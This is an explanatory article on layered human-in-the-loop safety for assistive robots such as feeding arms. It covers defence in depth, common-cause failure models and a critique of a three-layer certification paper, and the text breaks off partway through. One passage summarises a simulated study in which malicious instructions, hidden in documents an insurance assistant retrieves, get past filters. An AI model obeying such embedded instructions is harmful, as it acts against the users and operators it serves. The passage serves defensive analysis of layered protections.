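# Layered human-in-the-loop safety in assistive AI: whether it reduces failures, and how to certify each layer independently

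## What is a layered human-in-the-loop architecture for assistive AI?

Assistive AI is AI that helps a person with an impairment to move, handle objects, communicate or manage daily life. Some systems work within centimetres of a person who cannot move out of the way, so designers often put several checks between the AI's output and the motors. Many designs have three layers. An intent layer infers or records what the user wants from speech, a switch, gaze, or muscle or brain signals. An authorisation layer decides whether a proposed action may start, using rules, an automatic check, a person's approval or a mix of these. A physical-control layer limits force, speed, position and contact while the machine moves, and can stop it. The architecture is "human-in-the-loop" when a person takes part in these decisions while the machine runs.

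Assistive machines differ a good deal. One kind, the feeding arm, picks up food with a fork and carries it to the user's mouth. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, describes an arm that attaches to a wheelchair or a hospital table. The user picks a bite in a web app, and the arm feeds it to them. Six people with motor impairments ate a meal with it in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. One of them, Jonathan Ko, then used it for ten meals at home over five days, according to the University of Washington's *Assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025).

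In a powered wheelchair, the AI can share the steering with the user. In *CoNav Chair*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted a commercial chair with a laser scanner and a camera, and blended the user's joystick signal with a computed route around obstacles. The 21 test drivers, none of whom had an impairment, had fewer collisions in this shared mode than when they drove by hand or let the chair drive itself.

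A brain-computer interface turns brain activity into commands. *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into five stages: recording the signal, removing noise, extracting the informative features, translating them into a command, and carrying out the command while showing the user the result. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man paralyzed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis who used an implanted interface at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present. The implant turned his attempted speech into text at an average of 56 words a minute and let him move a computer cursor. Other interfaces control machines, such as the wearable one described in UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot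 Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), in which an AI helper infers the user's goal and helps a robot arm move blocks.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical care robot in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. A caregiver tells it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, check on the residents, bring them water if they need it, and disturb nobody during rest periods. A large language model turns the instruction into a plan.

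### What each layer has to go on

Separating the layers makes sense for the care robot because different problems become detectable at different times. Before the robot sets off, software can compare the plan with the request and with standing rules, without any sensor data. It can catch a plan that drops the condition about water, enters a bedroom during rest hours, or takes a running camera through a bathroom. But Room 15 may be closed for a clinical procedure, or the corridor to Room 12 may be too dim for full speed, and the software can't establish either until the robot has sensed its surroundings. Other problems arise only while the robot is moving, such as a resident stepping into the corridor or the arm pressing too hard while handing over a glass.

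The system therefore receives the request and the rules first, then the state of the room, then live forces and motion. Bensalem and colleagues name their layers user, operational and functional, and draw the first boundary slightly differently, since their user layer checks policy as well as intent. Each layer can set maximum speeds and forces and forbidden areas for the layers below. The robot obeys the lowest maximum and stays out of every forbidden area. Lower layers also send information back up. For example, when someone has rearranged the furniture in Room 18 and blocked the delivery point, the lowest layer sends up a new obstacle map and the top layer can revise the plan.

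Bensalem and colleagues go further and argue that at least three layers are needed. Their proof establishes less than their title suggests, because it allows a single component to contain all three stages. The CoNav wheelchair is roughly such a case. Its software repeatedly solves one optimisation problem, in which the joystick signal helps to set the path the chair should follow, one constraint keeps the chair in free space, and another keeps the motor commands within a permitted range. The chair can drive with intent, authorisation and physical control combined in this way, but its designers can't examine one layer without the others. Driving also has no clear moment when a proposed action waits for permission, so the three-layer description fits a wheelchair less well than it fits assisted feeding.

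Engineers can also divide the same machine by type of component. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *From bits to atoms*, using four layers (physical interaction, system and middleware, algorithm and decision, cloud and data), and state that other divisions are possible. Their approach helps in tracing how a fault or an attack spreads, but dividing by decision is more useful for identifying which check should have caught a given error.

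The authorisation layer is the least familiar of the three. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) defines "physical action authorization" as the decision whether a proposed action should run in the current state and under the current constraints. The paper places this decision between content filters for language models, which examine words, and motion controllers, which examine forces and positions. It also requires that someone be able to reconstruct the decision later, which matters a great deal after an accident.

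### Where the person stands

A person can give the command, approve the action before it starts, or watch it and stop it. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, treat the human as team leader, who sets the goals, makes the decisions at critical points and steps in when the machine goes wrong. How much of the movement itself stays with the person is a separate choice. They write a common blending rule as

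$$u_{final} = (1-\alpha)\,u_{human} + \alpha\,u_{AI}$$

where each *u* is a control signal, such as a velocity, and α runs from 0 (the person has full control) to 1 (the machine has). Some systems raise α as the software becomes more confident about what the user wants.

Different people can fill different roles in the loop. In the feeding study in *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022), which had eleven able-bodied participants, the arm paused at each major planning phase until a supervisor confirmed that it could move towards the participant. Both the supervisor and the participant had access to an emergency stop. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), the user steers a home robot with muscle signals, and a researcher or caregiver can press a stop button on the robot's head. The feeding robot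 in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) had a power cut-off that either the user or a caregiver could use, and its browser window became one large stop button during a task.

Often, though, one user fills every position. With the Washington feeding arm, the user chooses the bite, starts the transfer to the mouth, can pause the arm in the app, and has an emergency stop within reach. The division of labour can also change. An optional "auto-continue" setting in the menu replaces the user's approval with an automatic check, so the arm advances as soon as its camera finds a face at the expected distance.

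*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human oversight as a separate layer around the task, made up of monitoring and intervention. This fits a nurse supervising a care robot better than it fits the feeding arm, where the overseer is also the person eating. Nanavati and colleagues found that participants who worked the app by voice or with a mouth joystick could not use those inputs while talking or chewing. Oversight also takes effort, and Chen and colleagues take up the objection that an AI helper turns users into supervisors who must keep checking its output for mistakes. They answer that the helper can report its confidence and ask the user when a signal is ambiguous, which would reduce the checking but not eliminate it.

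### One bite, from plate to mouth

In this composite example, a robot arm feeds a woman with paralysis. She commands it by gaze and confirms with a switch beside her head. If she presses the switch while the arm is moving, the arm stops. The arm is essentially the Washington arm, which users controlled by voice, stylus, touch or mouth joystick. The gaze control resembles that in *Eye-Tracking-Driven Control in Daily Task Assistance for Assistive Robotic Arms* (2026), where the user starts a task by looking at its pictogram for a set time.

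She wants a piece of chicken. The arm waits above the plate and sends its camera picture to a screen, and she looks at the chicken until the system accepts the choice. The length of that look, called the dwell time, is already a safety setting. *Using Variable Dwell Time to Accelerate Gaze-Based Web Browsing with Two-Step Selection* (2017) explains that a shorter dwell makes selection faster but unintended selections more frequent. In the Washington system, an image model then offers three outlines of the chosen item and the user picks one, which gives her a chance to notice if the model has outlined the potato instead. The intent layer now has her request and her stored preferences for how close the fork should come and how fast, but no information about where her face is.

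The arm skewers the chicken, rests, and on the user's signal moves to a position from which the camera can see her. The authorisation layer can then start its checks. A detector looks for her face, while the planning software models the space around her body and wheelchair as an obstacle and rejects any plan that would turn a joint too far. She then decides whether to press the switch. She may leave it alone because she is coughing, a friend has just asked her a question, or she no longer wants the chicken. All three appear in a list of things that go wrong at meals, which Nanavati and colleagues compiled with a man who had quadriplegia and had worked with them for years.

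She presses, and the fork travels in a straight line towards her mouth. From here on, the physical-control layer works from live measurements. The Washington arm stops moving if the force on the fork exceeds 1 newton near the face, about the weight of a 100-gram object. The threshold is 4 newtons for most other movements and about 50 while the fork pushes into food. A watchdog program checks 60 times a second that the force sensor and the emergency stop are connected and that nobody has pressed the stop. If its all-clear signal doesn't arrive for half a second, the arm halts. The 1-newton limit protects her face only if the software correctly identifies the phase of the meal, since the limit for stabbing chicken would be far too high at her lips.

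### What counts as a failure

Failures of such a device fall into three kinds. The most obvious is injury, such as a fork in the eye. When poor lighting at home made the face detection unreliable, Ko did not want the arm approaching his eyes by itself, so he steered it to his mouth manually.

Another kind is an action that the user did not want, whether or not it hurts anyone. In the muscle-signal study, the robot's arm and wrist touched the user's torso after a steering error but caused no injury. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira, 2026) reports that VoicePilot, an earlier voice-controlled feeding robot, did things its users had not intended when their commands were ambiguous. An unwanted action can occur even when every sensor works, because people change their minds between choosing a bite and receiving it.

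The remaining kind is failure to act when the user needs help. An arm that stands still can leave the user without dinner, or dependent on someone else for another evening, even though an engineer may be tempted to count it as safe. Kashyap and colleagues interviewed a woman who often does not eat when she dines out with friends and takes the food home instead. If a device meant to help her eat at the table did not move, she would still have to go without eating there.

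A **miss** is a harmful or unwanted action that a layer lets through, and a **false stop** is a safe, wanted action that it blocks. A miss may not lead to injury or an unwanted action, because another layer may still catch it. A false stop does cause a failure to act, at least briefly, because any one layer can keep the arm still. A failure to act can also happen without a false stop, for example when the fork fails to pick up the chicken.

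False stops occur as soon as real people use these machines. Ko's arm sometimes rejected every plan for reaching a bite because each would have turned a joint past its threshold, and he had to move it by hand first. *WAFFLE* (2025) describes a feeding robot that used wearable sensors to decide when to stop and go. Participants opened their mouths early in anticipation of the food, which stopped the arm. The researchers then had the arm complete its path once it was within 5 centimetres of the mouth. This prevents the false stop, but the timing software can no longer stop the arm over those last centimetres if the user changes her mind, so another safeguard must be able to stop it.

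Any layer can avoid all misses by blocking everything, as Bensalem and colleagues concede about their own architecture. A buyer or regulator can therefore learn very little from a miss rate without the false-stop rate, measured on the same users and tasks.

The first question about such a device is whether its layers reduce injuries, unwanted actions and failures to act. How much protection an extra layer adds depends on which errors it can catch and whether it tends to fail at the same time as the others. The second question is who should verify each layer, and how. The Washington arm combines a commercial robot, a pre-trained image model, the university's own software, and whatever phone and accessibility tools the user already has, so no single maker is responsible for the whole system. Bensalem and colleagues want every layer to be independently certified, which would first require someone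 to specify what each layer is guaranteed to do, for which users and in which rooms.

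## When do several layers reduce risk, and by how much?

Defence in depth means using several protections so that a system stays safe if one fails. *Defense in Depth*, a history page from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the idea to the French and German armies of the First World War, which dug deep systems of connected trenches and strong points to prevent a breakthrough. Nuclear engineers had adopted the idea by 1957, when a reactor-accident study called for "multiple lines of defense" against the release of radioactive material (quoted in Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016). *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, the 2016 review that quotes the study, also found that NRC documents had not defined the term consistently over the years.

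The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set out the standard nuclear version, which has five levels, in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996). First, careful design and construction keep the plant running normally. Second, control and monitoring systems correct disturbances. Third, safety systems contain the accidents designers planned for. Fourth, further measures limit a severe accident. Fifth, an emergency response outside the plant protects the public if radioactive material escapes. Each level acts when the one before it has failed, so the IAEA treats independence between levels as a key element. Its *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses five levels.

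Chemical engineers use a stricter method called layer of protection analysis. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *LOPA*, analysts take one pair of cause and consequence at a time. They count a safeguard as a layer only if it is effective, auditable, and independent of both the initiating event and the other layers. They then combine the frequency of the initiating event with the probability that each layer fails when needed. The consultancy Primatech points out that the same safeguard may qualify for one hazard and not for another. For example, a spoken "stop" could count as a layer against a feeding arm that heads for the wrong place, but not against a bite that arrives while the user is still chewing, because the full mouth that makes the bite unwelcome also prevents the command.

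Drouin and colleagues describe two schools of thought on why designers should add layers. "Structuralists" ask of each barrier what would happen if it failed, and require certain further protections however unlikely the failure seems. "Rationalists" estimate the risk first, then add protections to make up for whatever the estimate may have missed. In 1999 an NRC advisory committee wanted engineers to justify the added measures as necessary, with numbers where possible, and to add more of them where the risk or the uncertainty was greater. The uncertainty is large for assistive devices. Six people each ate one meal with the Washington feeding arm, and one of them ate ten more at home, which is too few meals to reveal a failure that happens once in ten thousand bites. That uncertainty is a fair reason to add a spare layer, but it doesn't show how much the layer would help.

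### Which layer can catch which error

Layers are **redundant** when each can stop the same hazard, so harm occurs only if they all miss it. They are **complementary** when each guards against a different hazard, so harm can occur if any one of them fails. The same two layers can be redundant for one hazard and complementary for another. The table applies this distinction to the composite feeding arm, whose user chooses food by gaze and approves each bite with a switch beside her head.

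| Hazard | Intent layer | Authorisation layer | Physical-control layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong food: the arm goes for the potato, and she wanted chicken | Yes, when she picks the outline | Yes, if she can see the fork before she presses the switch | No |
| Allergen: the chicken has a peanut sauce | No, because chicken is what she asked for | Yes, if it has her allergy list and can identify the sauce | No |
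| Late bite: she starts coughing after approving it | No, unless it goes on reading her signals | No, because she has already approved | Yes, if she can still press the switch to stop the arm |
| Excess force: the fork presses on her lip | No | No, because there is no contact to measure yet | Yes, through the force limit |
| Misplaced face: the camera software puts her mouth 5 cm too high | No | Only if she notices, since the automatic check uses the same camera | Partly, because the force limit acts only after the fork has touched her |

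Serving the wrong food is the only failure that two layers can catch in time. The allergen, the late bite and the excess force each depend on one layer. If the system misjudges where the face is, the 1-newton force limit is a weak backup because the fork may be touching an eye.

Nuclear engineers also face hazards with no second layer. The IAEA's example is the sudden failure of a reactor pressure vessel, for which independent levels of protection may not be feasible. Designers rely instead on the choice of materials, periodic inspection and extra safety margins. The equivalents for excess force would be a blunt, flexible fork, a low force limit and regular sensor tests. A better intent layer would not reduce the risk in the table's excess-force row.

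Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, show the same pattern with a simulated AI assistant in an insurance office. They invented the detection rates, so the results illustrate the arithmetic and are not evidence about real products. When a user typed a malicious instruction directly, the model refused 60% of the time, an input filter caught 70% and an output filter caught 50%, so 6% got through. When the instruction was hidden in a document that the assistant looked up, the input filter reduced the attacker's success rate only from 80% to 76%, because it never examined such documents. The output filter reduced the rate to 42%, and a fourth protection, a separate model that read untrusted documents and had no permissions, reduced it to 4.2%. A request for a file that the user had no right to see passed the model and both filters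 every time, and only access control on the documents stopped it. All these attacks faced the same stack of layers, so a buyer could have learned very little from the number of layers alone.

### Layers that can stop the same hazard

Suppose three layers can each stop a hazard, and each misses it 10% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases. If they always miss the same cases, all three miss it in 10% of cases, and two of the layers add nothing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes this comparison for ten techniques meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. If each technique fails 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion when their failures are independent and one in ten when they are perfectly correlated.

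The beta-factor model is a simple way to handle the cases in between. It splits each layer's misses into two groups. A fraction β comes from a common cause that makes every layer miss at once, and the rest occur independently. If each layer's miss rate is *q*, the common cause strikes with probability β*q*, and each layer misses for reasons of its own with probability (1 − β)*q*. All three miss either because the common cause has struck or because three separate misses happen to coincide:

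$$P(\text{all three miss}) \approx \beta q + \big((1-\beta)\,q\big)^3$$

With *q* = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the common cause contributes 0.01. The coincidence contributes 0.09³, or about 0.0007. The total is about 1.07%. (The formula is approximate because it ignores the overlap between the two routes, but an exact calculation also rounds to 1.07%.)

When the layers share a tenth of their misses (β = 0.1), the joint miss rate is more than ten times the rate for independent layers. Nearly all of that rate comes from the common cause, which more layers of the same kind can't remove. A fourth layer would only lower the rate from 1.07% to 1.01%, and no number of further layers would bring it below 1%. With the original three layers, halving β to 0.05 would lower the rate to 0.59%.

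*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) describes one way to estimate β for nuclear control systems. Assessors grade a design on eight sub-factors, add up the points for each grade and divide by 51,000. The worst grade on every sub-factor gives β = 0.3, and the best gives 0.001. For three layers that each miss 10%, the joint miss rate would fall from 3.03% to 0.11% across that range, even if each layer's own miss rate stayed the same. The grades add some structure to expert judgement, but they are still judgements, so a low score does not show that a measured β would be low.

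The model also assumes that either one layer misses or all of them do. In a real device, two layers may depend on one camera while the third has its own sensor, so two can miss together without the third. The alpha-factor model allows for this by assigning separate fractions to failures of exactly one, two or three components. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) explains that the model is useful in practice because it separates how often a component fails, which analysts generally know a lot about, from how often several fail together, which they know very little about. Uncertainty about the second therefore stays visible even when data on the first are good.

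Risk also depends on which layer has failed. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) studies systems in which one shock can disable any number of components, and shows that two systems with equally many broken parts can differ sharply in how long they will keep working. If the feeding arm loses its force sensor, no layer in the table still protects against excess force, even if all the others work. The Washington arm halts in that situation, which matches the IAEA's rule that having several elements of defence does not justify running without one of them.

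Drouin and colleagues point out that a ship with four reasonably reliable engines is less likely to be left without power than a ship with one excellent engine, and that engines of different types are safer still. Dung and Mai likewise argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from the existing ones over a technique that fails less often. If an existing layer misses 10% of wrong foods, adding a layer that misses only 5%, all of which the existing layer also misses, leaves a joint miss rate of 5%. Adding a layer that misses 30%, but independently of the existing layer, leaves a joint miss rate of 3%.

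### Layers that guard against different hazards

Now suppose that each of three layers is the only protection against its own hazard, and that each fails in 1% of meals. A meal goes wrong if any layer fails, so at most 3% of meals go wrong. If the failures are independent, the rate is 1 − 0.99³, or about 2.97%. If the layers always fail in the same meals, it is 1%. Correlation therefore appears to reduce the failure rate here, even though it greatly increased the rate for redundant layers.

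The reason is easiest to see with 100 meals in which each layer fails exactly once. If the three failures fall in three different meals, complementary layers give three bad meals, while redundant layers give none, because each time two other layers are still working. If all three failures fall in the same meal, either arrangement gives one bad meal. For two layers A and B, the rule is

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B)$$

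where each letter stands for that layer's failure. The overlap, *P*(A and B), is the whole of the risk for redundant layers. For complementary layers it is what one subtracts to avoid counting the same bad meal twice.

Designers should still avoid building complementary layers that fail together. The 1% includes all bad meals regardless of severity, and a meal with both an allergen and a fork pressed too hard is worse than a meal with either. The reduction in bad meals is also small. If a tenth of failures come from a common cause (β = 0.1), the total failure rate for complementary layers falls from 2.97% to about 2.8%. For three redundant layers that each fail 1% of the time, the same β raises the joint failure rate about a thousandfold, from 0.0001% to 0.1%. Since a real device has both kinds of layer, its designers should nearly always prefer independence.

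For the whole device, a cautious estimate takes each hazard in turn, multiplies how often it arises by the joint miss rate of the layers that can catch it, and adds up the results. Some invented numbers show how this can guide a design:

- The arm targets the wrong food in 5% of bites. Two layers can catch this, each misses 10%, and β is 0.1, so their joint miss rate is 1.81%. Harm: 0.09% of bites.
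- An allergen turns up in 0.5% of bites, and the one layer that can catch it misses 20%. Harm: 0.10% of bites.
- Excess force arises in 1% of bites, and the one layer that can catch it misses 1%. Harm: 0.01% of bites.

The total is about 0.2%, or one bite in 500. A third check for the wrong food would lower it by about 0.04 percentage points. A second, independent allergen check would lower it by 0.08 percentage points, even if it also missed 20%, and would prevent a more dangerous error.

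### Does safe operation require three layers?

Bensalem and colleagues give each of their three layers a contract with an assumption, a guarantee and a probability that the guarantee holds. For the care robot, the top layer assumes that an authorised caregiver made the request. It guarantees that the plan visits only permitted rooms, keeps the condition about bringing water, and breaks no policy. The middle layer takes that guarantee as its assumption. It guarantees that the robot acts only within its operating conditions, so it blocks the visit to Room 15 during the clinical procedure and imposes a speed limit in the dim corridor. The bottom layer assumes those conditions hold. It guarantees that the robot hits nobody, that contact forces stay below a maximum, and that any violation leads to a correction or a safe stop.

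Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption, so the contracts don't guarantee that one layer will catch another's failure. If the middle layer wrongly clears a corridor, the bottom layer's assumption is false and its guarantee lapses just when defence in depth would need it. The bottom layer may well still stop the robot in time, but its contract no longer guarantees this. Bensalem and colleagues recognise the problem and propose contracts that weaken in proportion to how far reality departs from the assumption. They add that this needs a way to measure the distance between intended and actual behaviour, which does not yet exist for plans written by language models.

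Their case for three layers starts from three requirements. The system must check intent and policy before execution begins, using only information available before it observes the world. It must check operating conditions against actual sensor data. And it must check motion while the motion is happening. They then try merging the layers in pairs:

- If one component checks both the plan and the operating conditions, it must either guess the state of the room in advance or risk letting an unauthorised plan begin.
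- If one component checks both operating conditions and motion, its verdict on the room shifts with every new measurement, and the motion controller has no fixed assumption to work from.
- If one component checks both the plan and the motion, it has to do one job before the robot moves and the other during the movement, so it contains a boundary anyway.

This is a good argument that none of the three checks can replace another, but not that they need three separate layers, since one component may run all three in sequence. Bensalem and colleagues have another reason for making the boundaries between stages visible: outsiders can't estimate or audit the error rate of a stage they can't observe. That reason is sound, but a robot with hidden boundaries could be just as safe and only harder to certify.

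The timing requirement is also stricter than its justification supports. Bensalem and colleagues want the intent check to precede any observation because physical actions are hard to undo, but looking at a room isn't such an action. In their own scheme, the check on operating conditions comes after sensing and before the motors start, so one component could examine both the plan and the surroundings then, before anything irreversible happens. An early check is still useful for the care robot, which has to travel to Room 15 to inspect it and shouldn't set out on a forbidden errand. The feeding arm, however, waits above the plate with its camera on, and it needs the camera to identify which item is "the chicken". Its user may also change her mind after every earlier check has passed, as in the late-bite row, so its intent checks belong both before and during the movement. Asking three questions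 about an action is sensible, but how many times to ask them depends on the device.

### The four formulas

Bensalem and colleagues call the system safe when all three guarantees hold. Their layers are therefore complementary by definition. Write *p*<sub>U</sub>, *p*<sub>O</sub> and *p*<sub>F</sub> for the probabilities that the top (user), middle (operational) and bottom (functional) guarantees hold, and *c*<sub>UO</sub>, *c*<sub>UF</sub> and *c*<sub>OF</sub> for the probabilities that each pair fails together. The four formulas are:

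$$\text{B1:}\quad P(\text{safe}) \ge p_U + p_O + p_F - 2$$

$$\text{B2 (as printed):}\quad P(\text{safe}) \ge p_U + p_O + p_F - 2 + c_{UO} + c_{UF} + c_{OF}$$

$$\text{B3:}\quad P(\text{safe}) = 1 - P(\text{at least one layer fails})$$

$$\text{B4:}\quad P(\text{safe}) = p_U \times p_{O|U} \times p_{F|OU}$$

In B1 and B2, a negative result counts as zero. In B4, *p*<sub>O|U</sub> is the probability that the middle guarantee holds given that the top one does, and *p*<sub>F|OU</sub> is the probability that the bottom one holds given that both others do. The paper evaluates all four for the care robot with illustrative success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. It assumes each pair fails together 2% of the time and all three fail together 0.4% of the time.

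| Formula | Information it needs | Result in the paper | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Each layer's own success rate | 0.770 | Valid lower bound |
| B2 | The same, plus how often each pair fails together | 0.830 | Not a lower bound |
| B3 | The same, plus how often all three fail together | 0.826 | Exact |
| B4 | Each layer's success rate when the earlier layers have succeeded | 0.857 | Exact, but with inputs that conflict with B3's |

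A lower bound of 0.830 can't be right if the exact value is 0.826. The error comes from a missing term. When one adds up the three failure rates, a run in which two layers fail counts twice, so one subtracts the pairs. A run in which all three fail then counts three times and comes off three times, so one has to put it back once. With *t* for the probability that all three fail together, the full formula is

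$$P(\text{safe}) = p_U + p_O + p_F - 2 + c_{UO} + c_{UF} + c_{OF} - t$$

B2 leaves out the *t*, although a footnote in the same paper includes it when calculating B3. As printed, B2 is therefore an upper bound on the true probability. In the worst case for a certifier, three layers fail together 1% of the time and otherwise work perfectly. B1 is then 97% and the pairs add 3 percentage points, so a certifier using B2 would rate the robot 100% safe when the true figure is 99%.

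A small change repairs it. Whenever all three layers fail, every pair fails too, so *t* can't be larger than the smallest of the pair probabilities. Subtracting that smallest value gives a bound that always holds:

$$P(\text{safe}) \ge p_U + p_O + p_F - 2 + c_{UO} + c_{UF} + c_{OF} - \min(c_{UO}, c_{UF}, c_{OF})$$

For the care robot this gives 0.81, safely below 0.826. In the case where all three fail together, it gives exactly 99%.

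B3 and B4 are both correct formulas, so they must agree for the same robot. They differ here because the paper's guesses for their inputs are incompatible. With the success rates and pair probabilities used for B3, the top and middle guarantees both hold in 87% of runs. This means the middle layer's success rate when the top layer succeeds is 0.87 / 0.95, or about 0.916, but the paper uses 0.94 in B4. B4's 3-point advantage over B3 comes from this mismatch, so it isn't evidence that the architecture performs better.

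With complementary layers and fixed success rates, more shared failure raises both the lower and upper limits on the true probability of safety. If each pair of layers fails together with probability *c*, these limits are B1 + 2*c* and B1 + 3*c*. Bensalem and colleagues also warn that more shared failure makes B2 look better while the true risk grows, but that would be correct for redundant layers, not complementary ones. A language model that serves several layers could still increase the risk by making each layer fail more often, but this would lower the individual success rates and therefore B1.

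The example of a weak layer is more convincing. If failing sensors cut the middle layer's success rate from 0.90 to 0.75, B1 falls from 0.77 to 0.62. Raising the other two layers' success rates to 0.99 brings B1 back only to 0.73, because neither layer does the middle layer's job.

Someone who tests each layer separately obtains three success rates and can calculate only B1. To promise 99% for the whole robot using B1, each layer would have to reach about 99.67%, which is a demanding standard. B4 could support a higher figure, but it requires the middle layer's success rate on plans that the top layer has let through. That rate can change whenever someone replaces the top layer, so it isn't a property of the middle layer alone. The corrected B2 requires the rate at which pairs of layers fail together, which an assessor can measure only by running them on the same cases.

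## Why do layers fail together, and how often?

The simplest reason layers fail together is that they share a sensor. If a carer wiping down the composite feeding arm knocks its camera out of alignment, the route planner and the automatic face check fail on the same bites, even though neither program has a bug.

Sharing an AI model has a similar effect. Suppose one model labels the food on her screen and later compares the chosen bite with her allergy list. If it mistakes peanut sauce for gravy, she sees the label "chicken with gravy" and the allergy check passes the bite. Using another company's model for the allergy check may not solve the problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) discusses AI systems that write, defend and test software, and lists what two of them can have in common: training data, model lineage, training procedure and vendor, tools and context, the method of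 checking, and the standard they check against. Changing the vendor changes the training procedure and some of the lineage, but models from different vendors often learn from the same public data.

Two layers that share no components can still have the same wrong assumption in their specifications. For example, both specifications might treat an open mouth as a sign that the user is ready. If she has switched on automatic approval, a yawn counts as a request in the intent layer and as consent in the authorisation layer. Testers who compare each program with its own specification will not find this error.

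An upper layer's error can also disable a lower one. Feng and colleagues observe that failures in robots rarely stay in the layer where they start. For example, the arm's force limit changes with the phase of the meal, so if the software above still reports "stabbing" when the fork reaches her lips, the limiter enforces the wrong limit.

All the layers also need power, a network and accurate timing. If one small computer runs both the face detector and the program that reads the head switch, a burst of image processing can delay both. The robotic arm then steers by an old face position and responds late when the user tries to stop it. A wireless link that carries both the camera picture and the stop command can also delay both.

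The user is often shared between layers too. She picks the outline of the food and later presses the switch. Forty minutes into a meal, she may be tired enough to accept the first outline without looking and then press the switch out of habit, so the potato gets past both layers.

A careful design review can find most of these links, but it is less likely to reveal situations that are hard for every checker. In a dim restaurant, for example, the image model may confuse potato with chicken in a brown stew, and the user may do the same when she looks at her screen. Layers can fail together in such situations even if they have different sensors, suppliers and operators.

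### How difficulty links independent layers

Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, illustrates this with an emergency cooling system that has two similar pumps, either of which is enough on its own. If one pump fails to start, the other is more likely to fail too, because the first failure suggests that conditions are hard on pumps of this type. If the pumps failed independently, the first failure would not change the probability of the second.

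Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the mathematics for programs. They imagined the whole population of programs that programmers might write to one specification. For an input *x*, the difficulty θ(*x*) is the proportion of those programs that would fail on it. Now pick two programs at random, so that neither influenced the other. On that input, both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

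$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

where *E* is the average and Var the variance, a measure of how much difficulty differs from input to input. The first term is what independence would predict. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard. Programs built in complete isolation therefore fail together more often than chance would predict, unless difficulty never varies. A high failure rate does not itself cause the problem. Two checks that each miss 30% of errors in every kind of situation can be independent, while two that each miss 1%, all of it in dim light, are not.

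A two-class example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the arm's software sometimes misplaces the user's mouth, and two checks are meant to notice. Separate teams built them, but both rely on ordinary camera pictures. The numbers are invented:

- 90% of the errors happen in good light, where each check misses 5%.
- 10% happen in dim light, where each check misses 55%.
- Within each kind of light, the two checks miss independently.

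Each check misses 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 10% of errors overall. From that figure alone, assuming independence, the expected joint miss rate would be 1%. The actual rate is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25%, because the tenth of errors that occur in dim light account for 93% of the joint misses.

The result also depends on where she eats. If she goes out more and 30% of the errors now happen in dim light, each check's miss rate doubles to 20% and the joint miss rate nearly triples to 9.25%, even with the same software. If the arm measures the light and does not operate when it is dim, the joint rate falls to 0.25%. This is the rate expected if the checks were independent, because the remaining errors are all equally hard to catch. However, she then can't use the arm in a dim restaurant.

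Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the builders to use deliberately different methods, so that each method has its own difficulty function:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance (Cov) is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than two independent programs.

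Suppose an infrared distance sensor replaces the second camera check in the example. The sensor supplies its own light, so it works well in dim rooms but has more trouble in sunshine. If it misses 5% of errors in dim light and 10.6% in good light, its overall miss rate is still 10%, but the joint miss rate falls to 0.75%. The sensor misses as many errors overall as the camera check it replaced, but it cuts joint misses by more than three-quarters because it and the first check do worst in different conditions.

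Both models describe averages over many possible programs. Littlewood warns that a particular pair may do much better or worse, so an assessor can infer little about a specific device from the average benefit. The models also assume that failures on any given input are independent, which is false in the case of the knocked camera. They were designed for several versions of one program, whereas the layers of a feeding arm do different jobs. However, Ghanem shows that the covariance formula still works when one component makes an error and another is supposed to detect it.

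### Many programs for the same job

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Engineers were already using pairs of such programs in aircraft and railway signalling, and some hoped that voting among several versions would make up for faults in any one of them. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write the same program without discussing it. The program reads radar data and decides whether to unlock the launch button of a missile interceptor, so it is a kind of authorisation layer.

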